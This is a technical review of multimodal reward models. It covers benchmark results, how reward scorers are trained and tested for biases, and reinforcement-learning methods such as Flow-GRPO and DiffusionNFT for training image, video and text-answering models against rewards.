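VL-RewardBench tests how well models judge text answers about images. Of its 1,247 pairs, 749 concern hallucination (describing something that isn't in the image), 317 concern reasoning and 181 are general questions. Papers report either overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally, or macro accuracy, which averages the three categories. The choice can change the ranking. In results collected by Chen and colleagues, Skywork-VL-Reward beats UnifiedReward-Think on overall accuracy (73.0% to 71.5%) but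 loses on macro accuracy (68.8% to 71.8%).

The highest macro accuracy among the 2026 papers covered here is 78.7%, which Jin and colleagues report for Omni-RewardModel-BT. *MSRL*'s 8-billion-parameter model reaches 77.5% with a majority vote over 16 judgements, and the paper reports 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The top score needs some caution because of an overlap between training and test data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found that 326 of the VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models that they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right on 80% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen that data. On the remaining pairs, the advantage disappeared. RLAIF-V was also the largest source of training data for Omni-RewardModel-BT, which got 94.2% on hallucination, so it may have seen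 some of the answers. (Its reported overall accuracy, 76.3%, is also inconsistent with its category scores, which imply about 84%.)

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images, and released 4,711 of them. The best models at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. *MSRL* now reports 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it averages the categories differently. That averaging raises GPT-4o's score from 71.5% to 74.9%, so it perhaps accounts for 3 of the 19 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the earlier models. The benchmark has much less room to separate the strongest judges than it did in 2025.

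### MMRB2

The successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), adds generated images. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing replies that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The responses come from 23 models and agents. MMRB2 does not cover audio or video.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) report a score of 77.0% for their own judge, the highest found for 2026. They put Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at 70% to 76%, and the best open models near 64%. MJ1 uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the result is impressive for its size, but its one-point lead over the best larger model could be chance.

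MJ1 must first describe the images, then list the claims in each response, check them against its description and score the responses. When Kumar and colleagues gave these instructions to the untrained model, its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 editing pairs. It also rose from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs, but that gain is small enough to be noise.

### Omni-RewardBench

None of these benchmarks covers sound. Jin and colleagues divide reward modeling into nine tasks and built Omni-RewardBench, presented at ICLR 2026, to test all of them. It has 3,725 pairs of responses, each with a written criterion for choosing between them.

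Three computer science PhD students wrote the criteria and independently labelled each pair as a win for one response or a tie. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the labels conflicted. The remaining labels should be fairly reliable, but the filtering also removed the pairs on which people's tastes differ. Scores on this benchmark therefore overstate how well a reward model will predict an ordinary user's choice on such pairs.

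The table gives accuracy with ties excluded. The numbers of pairs and ties are calculated from the percentages in the paper, and the averages leave out the team's own reward models.

| What the model judges | Pairs (ties) | Source of the responses | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 417 (51) | 13 language models | 78.4 | 88.3 |
| Text answers about images | 528 (98) | 14 models | 68.6 | 76.3 |
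| Text answers about video | 443 (63) | 4 models | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Text answers about audio | 357 (23) | 4 models | 66.4 | 75.5 |
| Generated images | 509 (68) | 27 generators | 64.6 | 73.7 |
| Generated video | 529 (63) | Up to 8 generators | 66.6 | 79.8 |
| Generated audio | 411 (15) | 1 generator | 52.6 | 66.4 |
| Generated 3D objects | 302 (38) | 1 generator | 63.5 | 79.2 |
| Edited images | 229 (22) | Many generators | 58.1 | 73.9 |

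These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. When ties count, GPT-4o averages 67.8% on the seven tasks without audio, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 66.5%. The paper names Claude the strongest commercial model, but it compares Claude's average on those seven tasks with GPT-4o's average on all nine, which is 64.6%.

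Models that did well on one kind of text answer tended to do well on others, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between tasks (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Correlations among generated images, video and 3D objects were mostly 0.7 to 0.8. A developer choosing a model to judge generated video can therefore learn something from its score on images, but should be more cautious about its score on text.

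### The weak results on generated audio

The six general models that could judge generated audio averaged 52.6% without ties, barely above chance, and 34.8% with ties. Only 15 of the 411 pairs are ties, so choosing at random and never calling a tie would have scored 48%. The models must have called far too many ties. MiniCPM-o-2.6, the starting point for Omni-RewardModel-BT, scored 54.8% without ties and 21.9% with them.

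The audio pairs may also be unusually hard to judge. All the clips came from one generator, Tango, so the two clips in a pair probably have similar faults, whereas the image pairs come from 27 generators of very different quality. Low accuracy on generated audio could be due to poor audio perception, close comparisons or both. Telling these apart would require measuring how often new listeners agree on the same pairs.

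Omni-RewardModel-BT got 64.0% with ties, nearly 20 points more than GPT-4o's audio version. Without ties, the gap is 13 points, so about a third of the lead comes from how ties were treated. Jin and colleagues fitted Omni-RewardModel-BT's threshold for calling a tie to the test itself. For audio, the best threshold apparently never produced a tie, since the model has the same number of correct answers with and without the tied pairs. GPT-4o labeled ties directly, with no threshold fitted to the test.

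Across the whole benchmark, choosing the threshold this way gave Omni-RewardModel-BT only about eight more correct answers than never calling a tie. So the threshold inflates its standing mainly by preventing the false ties that lowered the other models' scores. A fair comparison would choose the threshold on separate data and choose one for the generative judges too, for example by asking them to rate both responses and treating close ratings as a tie.

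### A different benchmark with the same name

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published at the ACL conference, is unrelated to the other benchmark of the same name. Models produced its labels and people checked them. Chan and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found three common failures: misperceiving the input, letting one medium dominate the others, and failing to combine information from several media.

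They also checked whether benchmark scores predict downstream performance, and found a correlation of 0.94 on data similar to the benchmark and 0.72 on different data. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line prediction from benchmark scores accounts for 88% of the variation in downstream performance in the first case and 52% in the second.

This supports choosing a reward model from a leaderboard, but Li and colleagues found cases where the benchmark score was little help and one where the scorer with the lower score was more useful.

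### Learning from edited captions

Li and colleagues trained reward models without human preference labels. They started with about 70,000 image captions and damaged them automatically. One edit changes a colour, number, size or position, such as turning a red fence blue. Others shuffle the sentences, attach the end of another image's caption, or replace the caption with one from another image. The original caption counts as chosen and the damaged one as rejected. The edits need no AI model, and producing 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core.

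The scorer itself is tiny. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reads the image, prompt and response, and its weights stay frozen. Li and colleagues average its internal vectors over the response tokens, at a layer some way below the top, and train one list of weights w to turn that average into a score:

s(x, y) = w · (average of the vectors for the tokens in y)

For the smallest model, w has 2,048 numbers. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, comparing every original caption in a small batch with every damaged one. (Li and colleagues chose the layer using a labelled benchmark, so human labels did play a small part.)

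What the scorer learns depends on how the rejected captions differ from the originals. In an idealised version of the training, the best possible score is, up to scale and a constant,

log (p(y | x) / q(y | x))

where p is the probability of response y among the originals and q is its probability among the rejected captions. If every rejected caption comes from another image, this ratio measures whether a response is about the right topic, and a correct caption may score no higher than a wrong one about the same scene. Changing one fact instead makes the scorer attend to whether the fact is right.

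Editing also keeps the author and style the same. When Li and colleagues instead used human captions as chosen and the policy's captions as rejected, the scorer got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to tell human writing from a model's, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters in the frozen network, scored 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. That is impressive for so little training, but GPT-4o is an old model. The scorer's macro accuracy was 64.9%, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 73.4%. On MMRB2, the trained scorer got 59.9%, while simply prompting the same Qwen3-VL network to compare the responses got 64.6%.

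### Two scorers with the same accuracy

To see what benchmark accuracy misses, Li and colleagues split the damaged captions into groups according to how much each edit lowered CLIP's score for the match between image and caption. They trained one scorer on the 15,000 pairs with the largest drops and another on the 15,000 with the smallest. (Some drops were small only because the edit came after CLIP's 77-token limit.)

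| Test | One scorer | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The two scorers are level on Multimodal RewardBench but differ by 6.4 points in judging hallucination. That gap is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions, because it is based on 749 pairs. The reasoning gap is less certain because it is based on 317. Li and colleagues also trained each scorer only once.

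The example shows a problem with averages more than with benchmarks. A second benchmark revealed the difference because it reports hallucination separately. Averaging its hallucination and reasoning scores would have hidden the difference again, since both scorers would get about 67.7%. Someone choosing a judge for image captions should look at the hallucination score first.

### A useful scorer with a lower score

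A reward model can detect damaged captions and still fail to choose the best of several natural ones. Li and colleagues had the policy write 16 captions per image and added damaged copies. Every scorer ranked the original caption above a copy with one mistake at least 93% of the time. But when the scorers picked the best of the 16 original captions, their picks were no more truthful than the policy's ordinary output.

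The measure of truthfulness was CHAIR, here the share of captions that mention at least one object missing from the image. A program computes it by comparing each caption with a list of objects that people have marked in the image. The policies' ordinary captions had a CHAIR rate of about 37%. Always choosing the best of the 16 captions by this measure would have lowered the rate to about 8%, but using the scorers to choose did not achieve this improvement.

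Li and colleagues then retrained the scorer on the policy's mistakes. They labelled captions using CHAIR and responses to questions by comparing them with the known answer. This gave 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt. Using the retrained scorer to choose among 16 captions lowered the CHAIR rate by 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). The reduction was 4.1 points on captioning prompts left out of its training.

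The same scorer fell from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, and from 76.9% to 68.8% on the hallucination pairs. So it got worse at judging hallucination in other models' answers, even though it got better at keeping it out of the policy's captions.

There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. First, CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measurement. The scorer may have learned to prefer captions that name fewer of the objects on CHAIR's list, which would lower the rate without making the captions more accurate in other respects. Second, benchmark scores didn't drop in every case, although the paper's abstract describes the drop as universal. On the reasoning part of MMRB2, the retrained scorer got 53.9%, slightly above the earlier scorer's 53.3%. With a 4-billion-parameter network, further training the caption-edit scorer on verified pairs raised its VL-RewardBench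 accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on generated images, using an object detector to check whether each image had the right objects, counts, colours and positions. For 160 difficult prompts, an image chosen at random from 12 passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with the retrained scorer raised the pass rate by 5.4 points, while choosing with a scorer trained only on text captions lowered it by 6.5 points. The same detector was again used both to label the images and to measure the results.

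### Why both findings can hold

Chan and colleagues compared more than 20 models, presumably of widely varying ability. A model with poor vision and reasoning will do badly both on a benchmark and in use, which produces a high correlation between the two. Li and colleagues mostly compared small scorers attached to the same family of networks, which lack those large differences in ability.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that benchmark accuracy and downstream performance both have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and follow a bell-shaped distribution. The table gives the chance that the model with the higher benchmark score is also better downstream:

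| Lead on the benchmark | Correlation 0.94 | Correlation 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97% | 77% |
| 1 point | 58% | 53% |

The two scorers trained on different edits were 0.6 points apart on Multimodal RewardBench. With a gap that small, even a correlation of 0.94 would give almost no indication of which was better.

That doesn't explain why the retrained scorer was more useful for captions despite being 6.4 points behind on VL-RewardBench. The likely cause is a difference in task. VL-RewardBench pairs come from other models, and about 70% of the retraining pairs were answers to questions rather than captions. The scorer learned to recognise this policy's errors and became worse at recognising those of other models.

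The kind of judge probably matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result in which VL-RewardBench accuracy correlated above 0.9 with Best-of-N success on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images. The judges in that study were generative models, which use much the same general skills to judge a benchmark pair as to check an exam answer. By contrast, retraining a 2,048-weight scorer on top of a frozen network can only change which of the network's existing features count towards the score, so a gain on one task can easily reduce accuracy on another.

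How the scores are used also matters. In Chen and colleagues' DPO experiment, two reward models with very different scores on VL-RewardBench produced almost equally good assistants. On Li and colleagues' hard questions about images, any outside scorer helped when the policy was often confidently wrong. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the most common of 16 answers was right 66.8% of the time, while the smallest scorer's choice was right 77.6% of the time. On two standard question sets, where the most common answer was usually right, choosing it beat using their scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

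Benchmarks are good for ruling out weak reward models, particularly when the benchmark tasks are close to the intended one. A lead of a few points shouldn't decide between the remaining candidates.

### A test on the policy's own samples

A developer can make that choice with a fairly small experiment:

1. Take about 300 prompts that resemble the intended use and keep them out of training. Draw eight responses to each from the current policy.
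2. Have each candidate reward model pick its favourite response to every prompt.
3. Show people that favourite next to a random one of the other seven, in random order and without the scores. Use at least three raters per pair.
4. Also show them the favourite next to the reward model's second choice. This tests it among the responses it considers best, which is where training will push the policy.

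If people prefer the response the reward model scores highest to a random response on 58% of 300 prompts, the true rate is plausibly between about 52% and 64%, so the reward model is probably helping. Comparing two reward models takes fewer human judgments if people see only the prompts where the models' top-scoring responses differ. The developer should also report results by type of prompt, since a reward model can have a good average and still fail on counting or on speech.

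A reward model's response to length should be checked separately. In Multimodal RewardBench's bias category, Li and colleagues' smallest scorer got 99.8% and a larger one trained the same way got 18.7%. These scores had little to do with bias, because the first scorer tended to favour short answers, the second tended to favour long ones, and length happened to predict the label. The direct test is to add a sentence that repeats something already in the response, or remove one that adds nothing, and see whether the score changes. A plain correlation between length and score is harder to interpret, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer.

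To test sensitivity to style, testers can edit a response's wording without changing its facts. A reward model meant to judge accuracy should prefer the original about half the time. Li and colleagues' smallest scorer preferred it 51% of the time, but a larger one did so only 29% of the time. For generated images, testers can change colour or contrast in ways the prompt doesn't specify, and also add flaws that should lower the score.

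Position bias affects judges that see both responses at once. Before Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1 to be consistent, it picked the first response about twice as often as the second, although each was the right answer half the time. A judge that picks the first response in two-thirds of such pairs must be wrong on at least a sixth of them. Testing for this bias requires running the whole judgement in both orders for every comparison and counting how often the preferred response changes. MJ1's training reused the first part of the written analysis with the labels swapped and regenerated only the evaluation and scores, which could miss a bias in how the model first describes the images. A scalar reward model that scores responses separately has no position bias, but Yang and colleagues' joint scorer could have one, so it needs the same test with shuffled candidates.

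Another useful test is to replace the image with a blank one or one from another prompt. Accuracy should fall to about chance, as it did when Kumar and colleagues tried this with MJ1's untrained starting model. If accuracy stays high, the reward model is judging the text alone. For audio, the same test can use silence or an unrelated recording.

These results apply only to the policy that produced the samples. Once training has noticeably changed the policy, the developer should draw new responses to the same prompts and repeat at least the human comparisons.

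## Training a model against the reward

A reward model scores a finished image, but an image generator makes that image in dozens of small steps. The training algorithm has to use that one score to adjust every step. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this credit-assignment problem as severe for images, because the reward is often available only after the last step.

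*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train a model against a reward. A developer can backpropagate from the reward through the sampler, or treat the sampling steps as a series of random choices and make the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely.

Both are easier to follow with a flow model as the example. Its training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

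x(t) = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × ε

At t = 1 there is only noise, and at t = 0 only the image. The network sees the mixture and learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points from the image towards the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step of size Δ the other way:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) − Δ × v

Suppose one number in the latent starts at 1.0 and the network predicts a velocity of 0.8 throughout. Four steps of 0.25 take the number to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In practice, the network predicts a new velocity at each step.

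### Following the gradient back through the sampler

Most reward models are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how a small change to each number in the image would change the score. The chain rule carries that information back to the generator's weights θ:

∂r/∂θ = −Δ × sum over steps of (∂r/∂x₀) × (∂x₀/∂x(t − Δ)) × (∂v/∂θ)

The first factor is the reward model's gradient at the finished image. The second measures how a small change at one step carries through the later steps to that image, and the third measures how the weights affect the velocity at that step.

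Backpropagating the reward score to the model's weights gives detailed feedback. A 512-pixel image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a latent of 65,536 numbers, and the gradient indicates which way to change each one. But everything between the weights and the score must be differentiable, including the decoder that turns the latent into pixels. This rules out scores from a program that counts objects or a judge that writes out a verdict.

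The main cost is memory. The chain rule needs the network's intermediate values from every step, so 40 steps need roughly 40 times as much storage as one. Three methods from 2023 reduce this in different ways:

- ReFL, which came out with ImageReward, runs most of the steps without storing anything. It stops at a random late step, has the network estimate the finished image in one jump, and sends the gradient back through that jump only.
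- DRaFT can use the whole chain, but its cheaper version sends the gradient through only the last few steps.
- AlignProp varies the number of steps it goes back through. It also recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them, and trains a small set of added weights.

A gradient that covers only late steps provides little direct signal about where to put the objects, because the early steps mostly settle the composition and the late ones the fine detail. It can still change the early steps, since all steps share the same weights. The gradient also points towards whatever raises the score fastest, which may be a texture that the reward model overrates.

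### Treating each step as an action

DDPO and DPOK, also from 2023, avoid differentiating the reward. They use the fact that a diffusion sampler can add fresh noise at each step. The network then determines only the average of the next latent, and the actual value is a random draw around it. The probability of the whole path from noise to image is a product:

P(path) = P(starting noise) × product over steps of p(x(t − Δ) | x(t), prompt)

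Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient of the expected reward is then

average of [ r × sum over steps of ∇ log p(x(t − Δ) | x(t), prompt) ]

The starting noise drops out of the gradient because its probability doesn't depend on the weights. The reward r appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from anything that returns a number. One of DDPO's rewards was the file size of the compressed image.

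Suppose the network's average for one number in the latent is 0.50, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the draw comes out at 0.58. Training moves the average up towards 0.58 if the finished image scores well, and down if it scores badly.

The drawback is that each image yields only one score, shared among all its random draws. Most of those draws had nothing to do with the score, and their effects cancel only over many images. DPOK adds a KL penalty. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both DDPO and DPOK became unstable with more than about 100 prompts, and that DDPO's objective always diverged when applied to a flow model.

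### Why Flow-GRPO makes the sampler random

Most recent image and video generators are flow models, and their usual sampler adds no noise after the start. Given the same starting noise and prompt, it always produces the same output. The method above doesn't work with this sampler because each step has only one possible result, so there are no alternatives to make more or less likely.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise at each step and correcting for it. The new step is

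x(t − Δ) = x(t) − Δ × [v + (σ²/2t) × (x(t) + (1 − t) × v)] + σ × √Δ × fresh noise

where σ sets how much randomness to add. The expression x(t) + (1 − t) × v looks arbitrary, but substituting the definitions of x(t) and v shows that it equals ε, the noise that the network believes is in the mixture. The sampler removes a little extra of the old noise to make room for the new.

Liu and colleagues set σ = 0.7 × √(t / (1 − t)), which is 0.7 halfway through sampling. In a ten-step run, the ordinary sampler's next step from there would reduce the noise from 0.50 to 0.40. The random sampler removes a further 0.05, leaving 0.35, and adds fresh noise of size 0.22. Independent noise combines by squares, so the total is √(0.35² + 0.22²), or about 0.41, close to the ordinary sampler's 0.40. In the limit of very small steps, the two samplers have the same distribution of latents at every stage. With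 40 steps, they produced images of indistinguishable quality.

Training then goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate 24 images with the random sampler, storing the latent at every step.
2. Score the finished images and convert the scores into group-relative advantages, the GRPO calculation described earlier.
3. At every step of every image, calculate the ratio between the probability of that step under the updated weights and under the weights that generated it.
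4. Increase this ratio for images with positive advantages and reduce it for those with negative ones, but stop once it leaves a narrow range around 1.

In the example with an average of 0.50 and a draw of 0.58, moving the average to 0.51 raises the likelihood of that draw by about 8%. The limit in the last step stops a single group of images from changing the generator too much.

Liu and colleagues also found that the images generated during training don't have to be good. They used ten steps per image in training and 40 in testing. The ten-step images had colour shifts and blurred detail, but GRPO only needs a comparison of the images within each group. Using fewer steps made training over four times faster with no loss in the final reward. Five steps were no better than ten and sometimes made training slower overall.

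The amount of noise matters more. With a noise setting of 0.1 instead of 0.7, the group's images varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Far too much noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Whether an object detector finds the right objects, counts, colours and positions | 63% | 95% |
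| Text accuracy | Share of the requested lettering that is correct | 59% | 92% |
| PickScore | Predicted human preference | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The first two rewards are programs rather than reward models. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. The largest gain was in placing objects correctly, from 24% to 99%.

In each case the test used the same kind of score as the training, so the results on prompts unlike the training prompts are more convincing. The generator trained with two to four objects per image, but its accuracy with five or six objects also rose, from 13% to 48%. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its score for flat spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

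The PickScore result is harder to interpret because PickScore was the training target and Liu and colleagues ran no human comparison. If two images for the same prompt differed by 1.59, PickScore would predict that 83% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. The ImageReward score also rose, from 0.87 to 1.28, but this is only modest support because ImageReward and PickScore learned from similar choices.

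In the same paper, Flow-GRPO beat both DPO and fine-tuning on the best image in each group. DPO did better with pairs regenerated every 40 updates, which fits the earlier point that fixed pairs go out of date.

### One advantage for every step

Flow-GRPO gives all ten steps of an image the same advantage. If an image has an advantage of 1.2, training reinforces the step that placed the dog correctly and, just as strongly, a later step that blurred its ear. This works on average, because good steps turn up more often in high-scoring images, but it wastes information. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) also points out that the advantage is constant across steps, and instead optimises over chunks of several steps.

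Xue and colleagues' DanceGRPO, published in the same month as Flow-GRPO, also uses one advantage for all steps. To find out which steps matter, the researchers trained on some and skipped the rest. The noisiest 30% contributed most, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all steps. They settled on a random 60% of steps, which saves computing time without ignoring any stage.

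DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in other ways. All 12 images in a group start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the noise added during sampling. Video training became unstable when Xue and colleagues used different starting noise. They also leave out the KL penalty by default because they saw little difference without it.

They compared their method with older ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training once on HPS-v2.1, a version of the Human Preference Score, and once on CLIP's score for the match between image and prompt:

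| Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO, with fresh pairs | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL nearly matches DanceGRPO, so the stronger argument for policy gradients is that they work with non-differentiable rewards and avoid the memory problem ReFL has with video.

Training FLUX, a newer image generator, on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval accuracy from 66% to 56%. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised GenEval to 69%, and HPS-v2.1 still reached 0.343. Xue and colleagues add the advantages from the two rewards instead of the raw scores, so that a reward with a wider numerical range doesn't dominate.

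For video, the researchers trained HunyuanVideo against VideoAlign's scores for visual and motion quality. They left out its score for how well a video matches the prompt because that score was unstable. The motion score rose from 1.37 to 3.85, which the paper reports as a 181% improvement. That percentage means little, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both scores would turn the same gain into 22%.

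Artists consistently preferred the outputs made after training to those made before it. They compared the two on 240 image prompts, 200 video prompts and 200 prompts with a starting picture. These comparisons are better evidence than any of the scores, although the developers chose the prompts.

### DiffusionNFT

Both GRPO methods need a random sampler and a record of the sampling steps that produced each image, whereas DiffusionNFT, also from 2025, needs only the finished images. It trains the flow model in the ordinary way, by adding noise to an image and predicting the velocity, and uses the reward to decide whether to move the model towards that image or away from it.

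The developer generates a group of images with any sampler, scores them, and converts each score into a number w between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. Training then adds noise to each image and calculates the true velocity v*, which is known because the developer chose the noise. In its simplest form the loss is

loss = w × (v − v*)² + (1 − w) × (2v_old − v − v*)²

where v is the new prediction and v_old is the prediction of the model that made the images. The second term is the mirror image of the first, reflected around the old prediction.

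Suppose the old prediction is 0.8 and the true velocity for this image is 1.0. If w = 1, the loss is lowest at v = 1.0, so the model learns to make images like this one. If w = 0, it is lowest at v = 0.6, the same distance from the old prediction in the other direction. If w = 0.5, it is lowest at the old prediction of 0.8, so an average image doesn't change the model's prediction.

*NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes DiffusionNFT as adjusting velocity errors at single steps, while Flow-GRPO works through the probabilities of the sampler's transitions. The simpler calculation apparently saves a lot of computing. The DiffusionNFT paper reports that the method is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and reaches a GenEval score of 0.98 within 1,000 updates, compared with Flow-GRPO's 0.95 after more than 5,000. The model started at 0.24 rather than 0.63 because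 it ran without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt but requires extra computation.

DPO for image generators uses a similar trick. The probability of a finished image is hard to calculate, so the method adds noise to the chosen and rejected images and compares the model's prediction errors. The loss falls when the model's denoising improves more on the chosen image than on the rejected one, relative to the starting model. In Pan and colleagues' own runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training against PickScore raised the normalised score from 0.768 to 0.869 with DiffusionNFT and to 0.849 with DPO. OmniNFT, covered earlier, extends DiffusionNFT to video with sound.

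### When the scores are almost equal

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which amplifies tiny differences. Four images that score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have a standard deviation of 0.0011. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The problem grows once training has removed the obvious faults, because the remaining score differences may come from the reward model's error.

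Pref-GRPO, from 2025, replaces the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Pan and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding "illusory advantages". The idea is that a judge comparing two images side by side can tell them apart more reliably than a scorer rating each one alone.

Win rates don't remove the amplification by themselves, though. If the judge ranks the four images in the same order as the scores did, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and dividing by their spread gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again. Even a judge that picks at random produces a sizeable update, because each image has three comparisons and can't win exactly half of them. The judge needs to be able to call ties. If it called every pair a tie, all the win rates would be 0.5 and the images would not change the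 model.

Pref-GRPO's benefit therefore depends on the judge being better at close comparisons. Win rates do help with outliers. If three images score about 0.5 and the reward model wrongly gives the fourth 0.9, ordinary GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of about 1.7, but a win rate can't reflect the size of its lead. However, the judge has to compare 276 pairs for a group of 24 images, the size Flow-GRPO uses.

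A remedy that takes less compute is to change the division. Some developers drop it, as Inworld did for speech. Meituan's 2025 report on LongCat-Video describes dividing by the largest spread among all the groups instead. If that spread is 0.1, the four nearly identical images get advantages between −0.015 and 0.015 and hardly affect training.

### Assistants that answer in text

Training an assistant to answer questions about images or audio is simpler. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing at random from probabilities that it has already calculated. The developer doesn't have to make the sampler random or estimate any likelihoods. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and GRPO gives every token the answer's advantage. (Some image generators also work token by token, and *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*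 (2025) covers several that use GRPO in the same way.)

Many questions about images also have a correct answer, so a program can supply the reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) gives a detailed account of this approach. The model takes in text, images, video and audio and answers in text. After supervised training, it goes through five further stages:

1. Preference optimisation. The model answers questions about images, and the developers label each answer by whether it is correct. They train on these with DPO and a second loss that learns from single answers.
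2. Reinforcement learning on text alone, with a mixture of checkable rewards and rewards from human feedback.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 74,000 image questions, including charts, mathematics, puzzles and where to click on a screen.
4. Reinforcement learning on about 120,000 questions covering images, video, audio and text.
5. More reinforcement learning on text.

Despite its name, the first stage uses correctness, not human preferences about images, to decide which answers count as good. In the multimodal stages, programs compute the rewards by matching text, checking multiple-choice letters, comparing mathematical expressions or measuring how close a click was to its target. For speech recognition, the reward is 1 minus the word error rate, so two mistakes in 20 words earn 0.9. Only the text stages use human preferences.

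Checkable rewards have a similar spread problem. If all 16 sampled answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the computing time is wasted. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will get all 16 right in 44% of such sets, compared with 19% for a model that is right 90% of the time. In the fourth stage, NVIDIA therefore kept only questions that the starting model got right between 10% and 90% of the time, or between 30% and 70% for questions about audio.

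Division by the spread is less harmful here because the difference between right and wrong answers is real, but it magnifies the effect of the checker's mistakes. If 16 answers are all correct but the checker rejects one because of its wording, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get 0.26 each. NVIDIA's developers also give part of the reward for format. They include about 4,000 questions that the model can't answer from the evidence, to teach it to decline.

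The finished model does much better than its predecessor. On a test of long documents, for example, it scored 57.5%, up from 38.0%. But the developers also changed the underlying language model and the training data, so the improvement doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

A checker can't determine whether the answer to an open-ended prompt, such as a request to describe a photograph, is helpful or pleasant to read. Yang and colleagues used 50,000 such prompts in the GRPO experiment described earlier. Besides the WildVision gain, training with the joint scorer raised Molmo2-4B's score on LLaVA-Bench, another test of open-ended answers, from 92.4 to 97.0, while training with the separate scorer lowered it to 91.6. With the joint scorer, performance held steady on 24 standard tests with short or multiple-choice answers.

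The two kinds of reward suit different questions, and a developer can use both in one run. A checker takes less compute and is harder to exploit for a question like "how many chairs are there?" Responses to "describe this room to someone who can't see it" have to be judged on their quality.

Long videos make this training slow, because the whole batch waits for the slowest answer. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) note in *Relax* that a batch with a 30-second clip can take ten times as long as one with only text. Their system lets the model keep generating answers while other processors update the weights. With it, Qwen3-Omni-30B trained twice as fast and reached the same reward, although some answers came from slightly older weights.

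### What developers say they use

Several companies described their reward models in 2025 and 2026. These are the developers' own accounts, and outsiders mostly can't repeat the experiments.

Xue and colleagues, who include researchers at ByteDance, wrote in May 2025 that production systems relied mainly on DPO and ReFL. ByteDance's reports from that year are consistent with this. The company describes using three reward models for its video generator Seedance 1.0, one for basic quality and the match to the prompt, one for motion and one for appearance. It trained the generator by maximising their scores directly, and says that this worked better than DPO or GRPO. In the DanceGRPO results, by contrast, DPO was far behind but ReFL and GRPO were close. The best method may depend on how well each team tuned the alternatives.

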